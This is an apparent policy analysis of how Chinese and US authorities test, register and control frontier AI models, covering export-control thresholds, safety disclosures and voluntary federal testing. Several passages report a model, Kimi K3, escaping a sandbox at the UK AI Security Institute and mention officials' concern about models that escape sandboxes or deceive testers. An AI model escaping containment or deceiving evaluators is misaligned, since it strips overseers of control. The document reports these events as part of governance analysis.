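In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should make the final decisions. The policy comes closer to imposing a duty than the frameworks do, but CNA mentions no penalty and no testing by officials. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the world's first of its kind.

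| Document | Legal force | What it covers beyond content | Can it make a developer pass a capability test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | guidance | loss of control | no |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | government policy | agents that escape operational control | no such test reported |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | guidance | cyberattacks, self-improvement, agents | no |
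| Agent standard | mandatory once in force | safety of agents | possible, depending on the final text |

The agent standard could change whether Chinese authorities test for dangerous capabilities, but its effect will depend on who does the testing. If only developers test their agents, officials will gain little independent knowledge. The standard might also miss a model that a company publishes without agent software, even if anyone can turn it into an agent within a day.

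### Who tests Chinese models, and for what?

China has many organisations that test AI models, but each lacks either an interest in dangerous capabilities or the power to demand a model before its release.

The industry ministry's new safety benchmark has the first of these limits. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts on 13 July 2026 to help build it. The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform that would help companies comply with the rules. The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same totals as in the filing standard, so the two lists of risks may well be identical.

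None of the six dimensions measures whether a model can break into a network or help design a pathogen. The benchmark will include "jailbreak" attacks, in which a tester tries to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. These attacks show how easily a user can get around a refusal, but the tester has to measure what the model can do once it stops refusing to learn how much harm would follow.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with an industry alliance that persuades companies to take part. Its 2026 programme includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This assessment is closer to a dangerous-capability test, but companies take part voluntarily and can presumably choose which model to enter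 and when.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest candidate for a state tester on technical grounds. It trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Its researchers have published a roughly hundred-page safety assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The newsletter Import AI found that the assessment's results agreed with those of Western laboratories. Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the WAIC report, calls the laboratory China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation centre.

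He also says there is little public evidence that the laboratory has the power to demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu (Z.ai), or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval. The laboratory builds its own models and has commercial interests, so a company would have good reason to hesitate before giving it unreleased weights.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly speaks for China abroad and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. Triolo reports that a year later the network had grown and its members had begun to specialise, with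 Shanghai building testing tools and Beijing working on which risks matter. He still describes a trusted national capability for independent evaluation as a future task.

The state can also measure cyber skills. In national trials of AI for cyber defence, 251 teams from 151 organisations searched for weaknesses in software, detected attacks and watched for suspicious behaviour by agents, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. Attackers can also use a model that finds software weaknesses, so the organisers may have learned something about dangerous capabilities. But they measured what participants could do with AI, and Zerkalo doesn't link the trials to permission to release a model.

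Secret testing is feasible in China, which has the experts, the platforms and some of the methods needed for it. But most of the known work by these experts and platforms is research on models that anyone can use.

### The quiet releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two releases in the summer of 2026 provided the best test so far of whether Chinese authorities check models for dangerous capabilities. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which observers compared with the most advanced American models. In July its competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which soon ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Both companies published the weights, so officials could not reverse a mistaken release. By then, governments had learned from Mythos what a strong model might do to computer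 networks.

Aqib saw no close scrutiny of Kimi K3 or of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released later, in August. He wrote that Kimi K3's release "without any fuss" made him think a more dangerous model was more likely to be released the same way.

The quiet releases count most heavily against a system in which officials test every leading model and often hold one back. They are weaker evidence against private consultation, because a telephone call before a launch leaves no public record. They are also weak evidence against a system that intervenes only above a high level of danger. Hogue-Spears writes that no Chinese company had yet released a model in the same class as Mythos. If he is right, officials with such a threshold would have allowed both releases.

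An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that threshold. Suppose an observer at first considers "no review" and "secret testing" equally likely, and ignores consultation for simplicity. She gives two such releases a 90% chance of going this smoothly if there is no review, and a 45% chance if secret testers examine every strong model and often delay one. The releases then double the odds of "no review" from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises its probability from 50% to 67%. If the secret testers act only on models in the class of Mythos, the chance of smooth releases is 90% with or without them, and her estimate stays at 50%.

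An incident in August made it harder to argue that the models went unscrutinised because they were harmless. Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. By then, anyone could already download the model. If a Chinese agency had tested it before July, the agency either missed this behaviour or didn't consider it a reason to stop the release. The simpler explanation is that no agency ran such a test.

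### What developers tell the authorities

There is better evidence that Chinese authorities talk informally with developers than that they test models. Aqib writes that developers communicate regularly and informally with regulators, which is plausible because the CAC stays in touch with providers after launch under the filing procedure. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce also discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Hogue-Spears reports that the talks included models the companies had not yet released. Officials therefore know that such models exist, and perhaps roughly how good they are.

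Aqib expects that a company with a very dangerous model would not only tell the regulator but also seek informal approval, because it would fear a crackdown if it released the model too hastily. This is a reasonable guess about the company's interests, but he doesn't name a case in which it has happened. In the same month that the press reported talks about restrictions, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressured them to keep their weights closed. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move away from open weights. None of these explanations suggests that officials were already approving each release.

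Formal contacts have increased since then. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This registration falls under China's export rules and does not by itself show that anyone tested the models for dangerous capabilities.

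### Why so few safety results are public

Companies could answer part of this question by publishing their own test results, but they rarely do. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm checked 857 models that these developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures.

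| Published safety information | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The third row follows from the others by subtraction. Of the 31 models with a result, 22 had none that outsiders could read by launch day, so people could not use the results to judge the risk before using those models.

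The count has several weaknesses as a measure of how many dangerous models went untested. It begins two years before the Interim Measures, and it gives every release the same weight, so a small model that does one simple task counts as much as Kimi K3. The published figures also don't separate tests of content from tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer that published only its model's rate of offensive answers might appear among the 31.

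SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies could have tested their models in private. Many certainly did test for content, because a filing includes an unpublished self-assessment. Hundreds of safety tests must therefore exist that outsiders cannot read, and there could also be unpublished tests for cyber or biological capabilities.

The forum post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* makes a related complaint, that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it published the weights of its v3.2 model. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. The same post reports that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, in which a developer commits to certain tests and explains what it will do if a model fails them. The lack of policies suggests that dangerous-capability tests were not an established routine. It is somewhat stronger evidence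 than the lack of published results, because a company usually has little reason to hide a general promise to test.

The count is therefore good evidence of how little outsiders can check, but much weaker evidence of what companies or officials do. All three explanations predict few published results. If testing happens in secret, the state would want the results to stay secret. If there is no review, companies would have no state deadline for producing results. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research aim of their own. If so, and if no rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities, many companies probably run few of them.

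### How likely is each explanation?

The evidence up to the summer of 2026 suggests that Chinese authorities did not regularly review models for dangerous capabilities. The published rules require no such review, the known testers have no power to demand models, and two of the strongest Chinese models were released without a visible pause. People who spoke with laboratories and regulators also had the impression that officials were concerned with content.

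The history of content review strengthens this conclusion. Officials never published an account of how they question chatbots, but outsiders found out anyway. Lawyers described the procedure to Bit Wise, and the computer games magazine PC Gamer covered the tests for "core socialist values" in *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators*. Companies also delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. Matt Sheehan, cited in Mint's August 2026 article *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*, has noted that testing requirements held up early launches and drove some companies out of generative AI. A capability review of similar size would have involved many of the same companies and lawyers, and would probably have become known in the same way.

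This argument is weaker for a small operation inside the security services. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks a secret frontier model is more likely than people assume. She notes that China kept its nuclear and satellite programme highly classified in its early years and built hidden industrial cities in remote regions. She thinks a model is easier to hide than a factory, because nobody outside China knows with confidence how much computing power it has or what its data centres are doing. The main difficulty would be people, because China's leading AI researchers are few, know one another and often have experience abroad.

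Her argument concerns how China might handle a future Mythos-class model. She and three colleagues estimated the probability of different outcomes, and they disagreed widely. One gave 65% to a staged release that begins with ministries and trusted companies. Aqib gave 45% each to a staged release and an ordinary one, while Zhang thought the most likely outcome, at 45%, was that the state would keep the model for itself. They illustrated these outcomes with a fictional model, GLM 6, and a fictional change to the CAC's registry in September 2026 that requires companies to assess cyber risks and give the state early access.

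There is partial evidence of informal consultation. Developers and officials talk, and at least once they discussed unreleased models. Nobody has described a conversation in which officials asked about dangerous capabilities and then allowed or delayed a release. Such conversations may well take place for a few leading models, but it would be wrong to call them a review while nobody knows what officials ask, what they test or whether they have ever refused a release.

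Most of this evidence dates from before September 2026, and official interest has clearly grown since. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That concern gives him an obvious reason to find out what Chinese models can do. The case that Chinese authorities do not review capabilities is therefore weaker for December than for July.

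### What the state knows about training

Hogue-Spears, ChinaTalk's writers, and Graylin and colleagues describe Chinese oversight in some detail, but none reports that officials have reviewed a company's training run. They write in English and rely partly on private conversations, so they could have missed an unpublished instruction to developers. The state's information about training comes from its data rules, investments and computing centres.

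Chinese authorities get their most regular information about training through the data rules, mainly from the self-assessment in the large-model filing. The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions also lists information on training data among the documents for the older algorithm filing. These filings give officials a real check on training data. But a company files when it wants to open a service, usually after the large training run has ended. If officials object to a data source, the company can filter the data for its next model or train the present one further. Officials have no chance to stop the original run, and they can't learn from the filing whether someone could have stolen the weights in the meantime.

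The state can also learn about AI companies' plans by investing in them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state-led investment funds, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and laboratories that local governments support. According to Graylin and colleagues, by the summer of 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, and central and local governments were seeking shares in other start-ups. A shareholder can ask about budgets, chips and plans before a training run begins, earlier than any regulator hears of it. But investors normally ask whether the money is well spent, and there is no public sign that state funds attach safety conditions to training runs or pass what they learn to the CAC. Some companies resist state investment because it could harm their business abroad, and officials would not learn about those companies' plans this way.

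Chinese authorities could learn about some training runs by tracking computing power. China is building a National Integrated Computing Network that pools machines from public and private data centres. If a developer rented chips from a state-run centre, the operator could estimate the size of the training run from the bill, but would not learn what the company was training the model to do or whether the model had begun to deceive its testers. Neither Hogue-Spears nor Graylin and colleagues mention any permit that a company needs before it starts a large run.

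The strongest companies may not use such centres for their largest runs. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese companies reach through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. But Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware, and Huawei planned to make its largest new system, with up to 8,192 linked chips, fully available in the last quarter of 2026. If more training moves back to China, state-run operators will see more of it. For now, a permit system for Chinese data centres would miss many of the most important runs unless it also covered Chinese companies' use of rented machines abroad.

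## Do China's export rules give the state a check on releasing model weights?

Reuters reported on 8 July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met leading technology companies early that summer to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best AI models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had taken part and that the limits might extend to unreleased models.

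Some details have weaker support. Two sources said officials had discussed both closed models and more open ones. Only one said officials had discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two said the scope was still undecided and might include only future models. Reuters could not learn how any restriction would work. The Commerce Ministry, the state planning agency (which also attended) and the three companies did not respond to the news agency. Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

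In answers to reporters' questions in October, the ministry confirmed part of this, saying it had heard the views of major companies before drafting new export rules. It did not name the companies or mention the theft offence or the limits on funding. None of Reuters' sources said that officials had examined an unreleased model, which they would not need to do to discuss a rule for future models.

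At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a much stricter system. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would go through a security review before release, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only in China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

### What Announcement 48 changed

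On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, need a licence for those it restricts, and only have to register the contract for any others. The government has used the catalogue for software before. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, it added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

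Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The ministries want to prohibit six of these and restrict the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

| Proposed status | Examples among the AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | generating and mutating malicious code; AI-assisted network attacks; agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; large models trained on "core data" |
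| Restricted | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; core technology of the most advanced large models; large models trained on "important data"; highly capable agents; design of advanced AI chips |

Unlike the 31 risks in the filing standard, this list includes cyber skills. The ministry told reporters that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that it wanted to keep AI under human control. But the catalogue only governs transfers abroad, so a Chinese company could sell a tool for finding software flaws to any customer in China without asking the Commerce Ministry.

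The prohibitions and licences are still proposals. Only an interim registration took effect at once, and it will last until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must enter the transaction in the ministry's online system if it

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad, which according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal includes a licence for model weights;
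- passes the technology's owner, or control of it, to a foreign entity;
- does anything else that the ministry says requires registration.

The duty also applies to exports that were under way but not complete on 16 October. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministry required registration while the draft was still open for comment. ChinaTalk also connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese authorities reversed the sale through a security review. Under the new rules, they could treat a similar deal as an export of technology.

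### Which models would need a licence?

A model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "globally leading" level, which means the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes the weights, important saved copies from training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company that publishes its weights may therefore still need a licence to share its training code with a foreign partner.

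No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had passed the parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design. The second Qwen model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, but only the 95 billion active ones count in the compute formula. Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The parameter test counts all 2.4 trillion, so it identifies large Chinese models that the compute test misses. But a developer can easily avoid the parameter test by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

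The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft lets officials consider overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and does not specify whose ranking counts. The invented company's model, with 400 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is below both numerical limits, but the company might still need a licence if a respected benchmark ranked the model ninth in the world for programming. If another benchmark ranked it fourteenth, the company would not know which ranking the ministry would use.

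Press accounts differ on how these tests combine with "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Bloomberg wrote that the draft would restrict models trained on important data *and* containing at least 2 trillion parameters or ranking in the top ten. Read literally, this would exempt a very large model trained on ordinary data. Three invented models show how much depends on one word:

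| Invented model | If both conditions must hold | If each is enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model, 30 billion parameters, 5% important data | free to export | licence |
| General model, 2.4 trillion parameters, no important data | free to export | licence |
| General model, 2.4 trillion parameters, 5% important data | licence | licence |

The right-hand column is almost certainly correct. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat models trained on important data as a separate item in the draft's annex, with its own exceptions. They note that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the other tests. ChinaTalk also reads the three tests as alternatives, and discusses training data under a different group of controls.

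There are two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data were lawfully available to the public. The other applies if they make up no more than 0.1% of the data the model used and three conditions are met: the important data did not substantially improve the company's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the company took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, the invented company could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data in its 20 trillion. For core data, a more sensitive category, Jincheng Tongda & Neal mention no such exceptions, and the export would be prohibited.

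### Three ways to reach a foreign customer

Suppose the invented model reaches the world's top ten, the draft has become law, and the company wants to sell to a bank in Brazil.

The company could keep the model on servers in China and let the bank send requests through an API. It would need no export licence for this, because the bank receives answers and never holds the weights. The ministry told reporters that the controls do not cover lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, or access through an API, an app or a website, even when the model is restricted. The draft is therefore much narrower than the limits on overseas access that Reuters' sources described in July. A Chinese company could offer customers around the world online access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and the ministry would have no reason under the rules on exporting large models to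 examine it first.

The company could instead publish the weights for anyone to download, including the bank. This would count as an export, and a restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry promises "automatic licensing and other" simplified measures for open-source AI. It says these exports should basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Once the weights are public, they fall outside the controls, like technology published in academic papers, and need no licence. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue is final.

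A prohibited technology presumably gets no automatic licence, since its export cannot be licensed at all. This could matter for a general model that writes malicious code very well. Its developer would say that its generality makes it at most restricted, while an official might call it a system for generating malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says a company should consider a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended use rather than rely on its name, but these criteria leave a lot of room for argument when a model has many uses.

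Finally, the company could install unpublished weights on an American cloud provider's server, near the bank's own systems. The ministry classes this as an export of technology, even if the company keeps its intellectual property and runs the model itself, because the weights have left China. It offers automatic licences for lower-risk arrangements, such as a cloud the Chinese company owns, so a foreign-owned server would probably need an ordinary licence.

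The difference between the last two cases is odd if the rules are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners. A company needs an ordinary licence to put the weights on one foreign server under contract, but only an automatic one to release them to anyone online, including foreign governments and criminals. If officials refused the ordinary licence, the company could publish the weights and the bank could download them.

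The export rules for frontier models make more sense as protection for commercial secrets than as a check on releasing weights, and ChinaTalk places them among the rules that seem mainly about intellectual property. An open-weight developer has already decided to give its weights away, but a company that keeps its weights or training methods secret has something a foreign buyer could take out of the country. The ministry can supervise that transfer without stopping the free downloads that made Chinese models popular abroad.

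### The first registrations

Developers began to use the interim procedure within days. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and had completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeated this the next day. Investors seem to have feared a worse outcome, since MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% and those of Z.ai, listed as Zhipu, by more than 8%, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

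These registrations are the best available evidence of how the rules work for open weights. The ministry's list of transactions does not explicitly mention publication, and someone who posts a file online has not signed a contract with a foreign buyer. But the form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open-source releases. The report about DeepSeek and MiniMax fits this reading.

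It is also surprising that these two companies were first, because by ChinaTalk's figures neither had released a model above 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, a new and larger model, or another item such as the one on agents. Or they may have been cautious, since exporters must judge for themselves whether the rules cover them, and an unnecessary registration is much less trouble than a dispute with the ministry.

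The process took at most six days, from the announcement to the post. That was enough time for an official to read a form and perhaps call the company, but a serious examination of two companies' models would have been difficult unless officials had begun earlier. The account rests on one state-linked outlet that was trying to calm foreign fears of a Chinese "AI ban". Reports of its post do not say which models the companies registered or what officials asked. The outlet had reason to leave out companies that were still waiting, so its post does not show that every company registered as easily.

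### Is registration a review?

Officials would learn little about a model's danger from the registration form. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies mainly have to identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the export's expected value. ChinaTalk also lists the technology's code in the draft and its level of secrecy. Neither account lists test results, safeguards or a copy of the model. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 reporting rule required red-team results.

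The company also decides whether its model is covered. For agents, the draft sets technical limits that include the length of the tasks an agent completes and its success rate, which at present the exporter has to measure. Neither the ministry's answers nor the law firm's guide mentions a test by officials.

It is less clear who would decide on an ordinary licence. The two ministries write the catalogue together, and the Commerce Ministry's Bureau of Security and Control collected the comments on the draft, according to IT之家's summary of the announcement. But the catalogue only lists technologies and does not explain how officials judge an application. Other laws cover that, as the Washington research centre CSET notes in its translation of the previous version, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Officials who assess a technology's commercial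 value may not know whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

China's export rules don't apply to a launch inside China. The invented company could open its chatbot to every Chinese user with a filing number from the CAC and never deal with the Commerce Ministry, so the rules don't seem to amount to a release review for that kind of launch. Open weights are different because a developer cannot publish a file on the internet and expect it to stay in the country. For an open-weight model, permission to export is in practice permission to publish, and the developer has to ask for it before taking a step that no government can reverse.

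The interim registration is a notification, in the terms used for other governments' powers. The final catalogue would add a licence, which the ministry intends to grant automatically for open weights. This is a weak check today, and it does not prove that China reviews the capabilities of its open-weight models. It does require companies to report certain exports to the state before they happen, a legal duty that did not exist when Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July.

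The ministry could expand this registration duty without much new law. It can require registration for more transactions by issuing a notice, and it could stop treating certain models as suitable for automatic licences. The CAC did something similar with its chatbot filings because it wanted to control what Chinese users read. The Commerce Ministry, by contrast, has publicly promised quick approval of open-source releases, and Chinese companies depend on those releases to win customers abroad. Probably only a serious incident, or a model that frightened the security services, would change that policy.

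### After 15 November

The comment period ended on 15 November. As of 4 December, the two ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue or an account of the responses.

The previous revision suggests that companies may have to wait for the new catalogue. The Commerce Ministry was collecting comments on the draft of that revision in early January 2025, according to Global Times' *Adjustments to China's tech export ban catalogue* (2025), and issued the final version on 15 July. If the new catalogue also takes about six months, it would appear in April 2027. It could easily take longer, because the 2025 revision was much smaller. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) lists one new technology, three removals and one amended entry.

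Developers will keep making their models larger in the meantime. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. If the threshold does not change, the parameter test will soon apply to most of China's leading developers. Until the final catalogue takes effect, developers have to register covered exports but are not bound by the draft's new licence requirements.

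## What does federal review in the United States consist of today?

An American developer normally needs no federal permit to launch a chatbot or publish a model's weights. Federal officials see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Several do so under agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A second arrangement, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, has existed since August, but the government keeps its text secret. In late September six companies also promised the White House that they would control and audit themselves.

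### Testing by agreement

In 2024, under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models with the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the centre access to unreleased models for national security tests, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Anthropic had recently shown officials how well a model could find flaws in software. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* said the White House was reportedly considering a working group on further oversight, which might include formal vetting before release.

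The centre has reportedly completed more than 40 assessments. Readers cannot tell from that total how many of the models were unreleased when assessed, or whether any company changed its plans because of a result.

One of its tests is public in outline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the data company Scale AI. Older tests mostly consist of openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce a good or a bad material. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. The test therefore covers two things a reviewer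 needs to know: how much chemistry the model can explain and whether its safeguards react.

CAISI has no statute of its own authorizing this work, so a developer can decline to sign an agreement, and a president can redirect the centre without asking Congress. The White House may already be redirecting it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

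The same report gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. The centre's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

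In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The halt makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss, because outside researchers can no longer compare the centre's findings with other tests and notice if they become suspiciously mild.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The order of 2 June allows 30 days and adds the Secretary of Commerce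 to the officials whom the designers must consult.

Section 3 of the signed text, which the government printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes three departments responsible for the design:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War, acting through the director of the NSA;
- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

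They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who takes part through the director of NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent body, therefore has a say in the design but does not lead it.

The departments had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The order does not specify who applies it to a particular model, though *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the NSA as administering the benchmarks.

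The threshold depends only on hacking skill, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws could fall outside the order. The amount of computation used in training doesn't matter, so the order could cover a small, cheaply trained model but not a giant one. This threshold is closer to the actual danger than a compute threshold, but because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't test its own model against it and has to ask whether the model is covered.

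For the invented company with the 400-billion-parameter model, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. While it is still developing the model, the company asks the government whether the model counts as covered.
2. Officials assess the model's cyber skills and compare them with the classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company during this time.
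4. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together.
5. The partners receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
6. The company releases the model to the public on a date of its own choosing.

The second step probably already involves some access to the model, since officials can hardly measure a model they have not used. The order sets no time limit for this step. The 30 days may therefore begin only after a first round of testing.

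The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some press reports, such as TechYes's, describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum time between release to the partners and release to the public. If a company gave officials access on 1 March and used the whole period, the partners would get the model on 31 March, and the public might get it the next day or in September. The company could also offer officials three days, because 30 is a maximum. If it released the model straight to the public without any partners, the order would give no date from which to count back.

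The partners matter because the order is mainly about defence. Another section requires CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. The Treasury has to form a clearinghouse where industry and government coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, hospitals and banks benefit from having it a few weeks before criminals do. Officials can arrange this without the power to forbid a release, but they need enough time, and the order lets the developer decide how much they get.

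For an open-weight model the head start is worth even more, but the order has no separate procedure for such models.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the signed order exclude such a requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

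The clause limits what officials can create under section 3 but leaves their powers under other laws intact. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If officials asked for a sixth week of testing, the company could refuse, but it could not sue them for breaking the order. This review is the form of state involvement classed as access for testing.

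### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework. It did not publish the document, disclose the measures used in the tests or say when companies would begin to use the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also did not say who had seen the text, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

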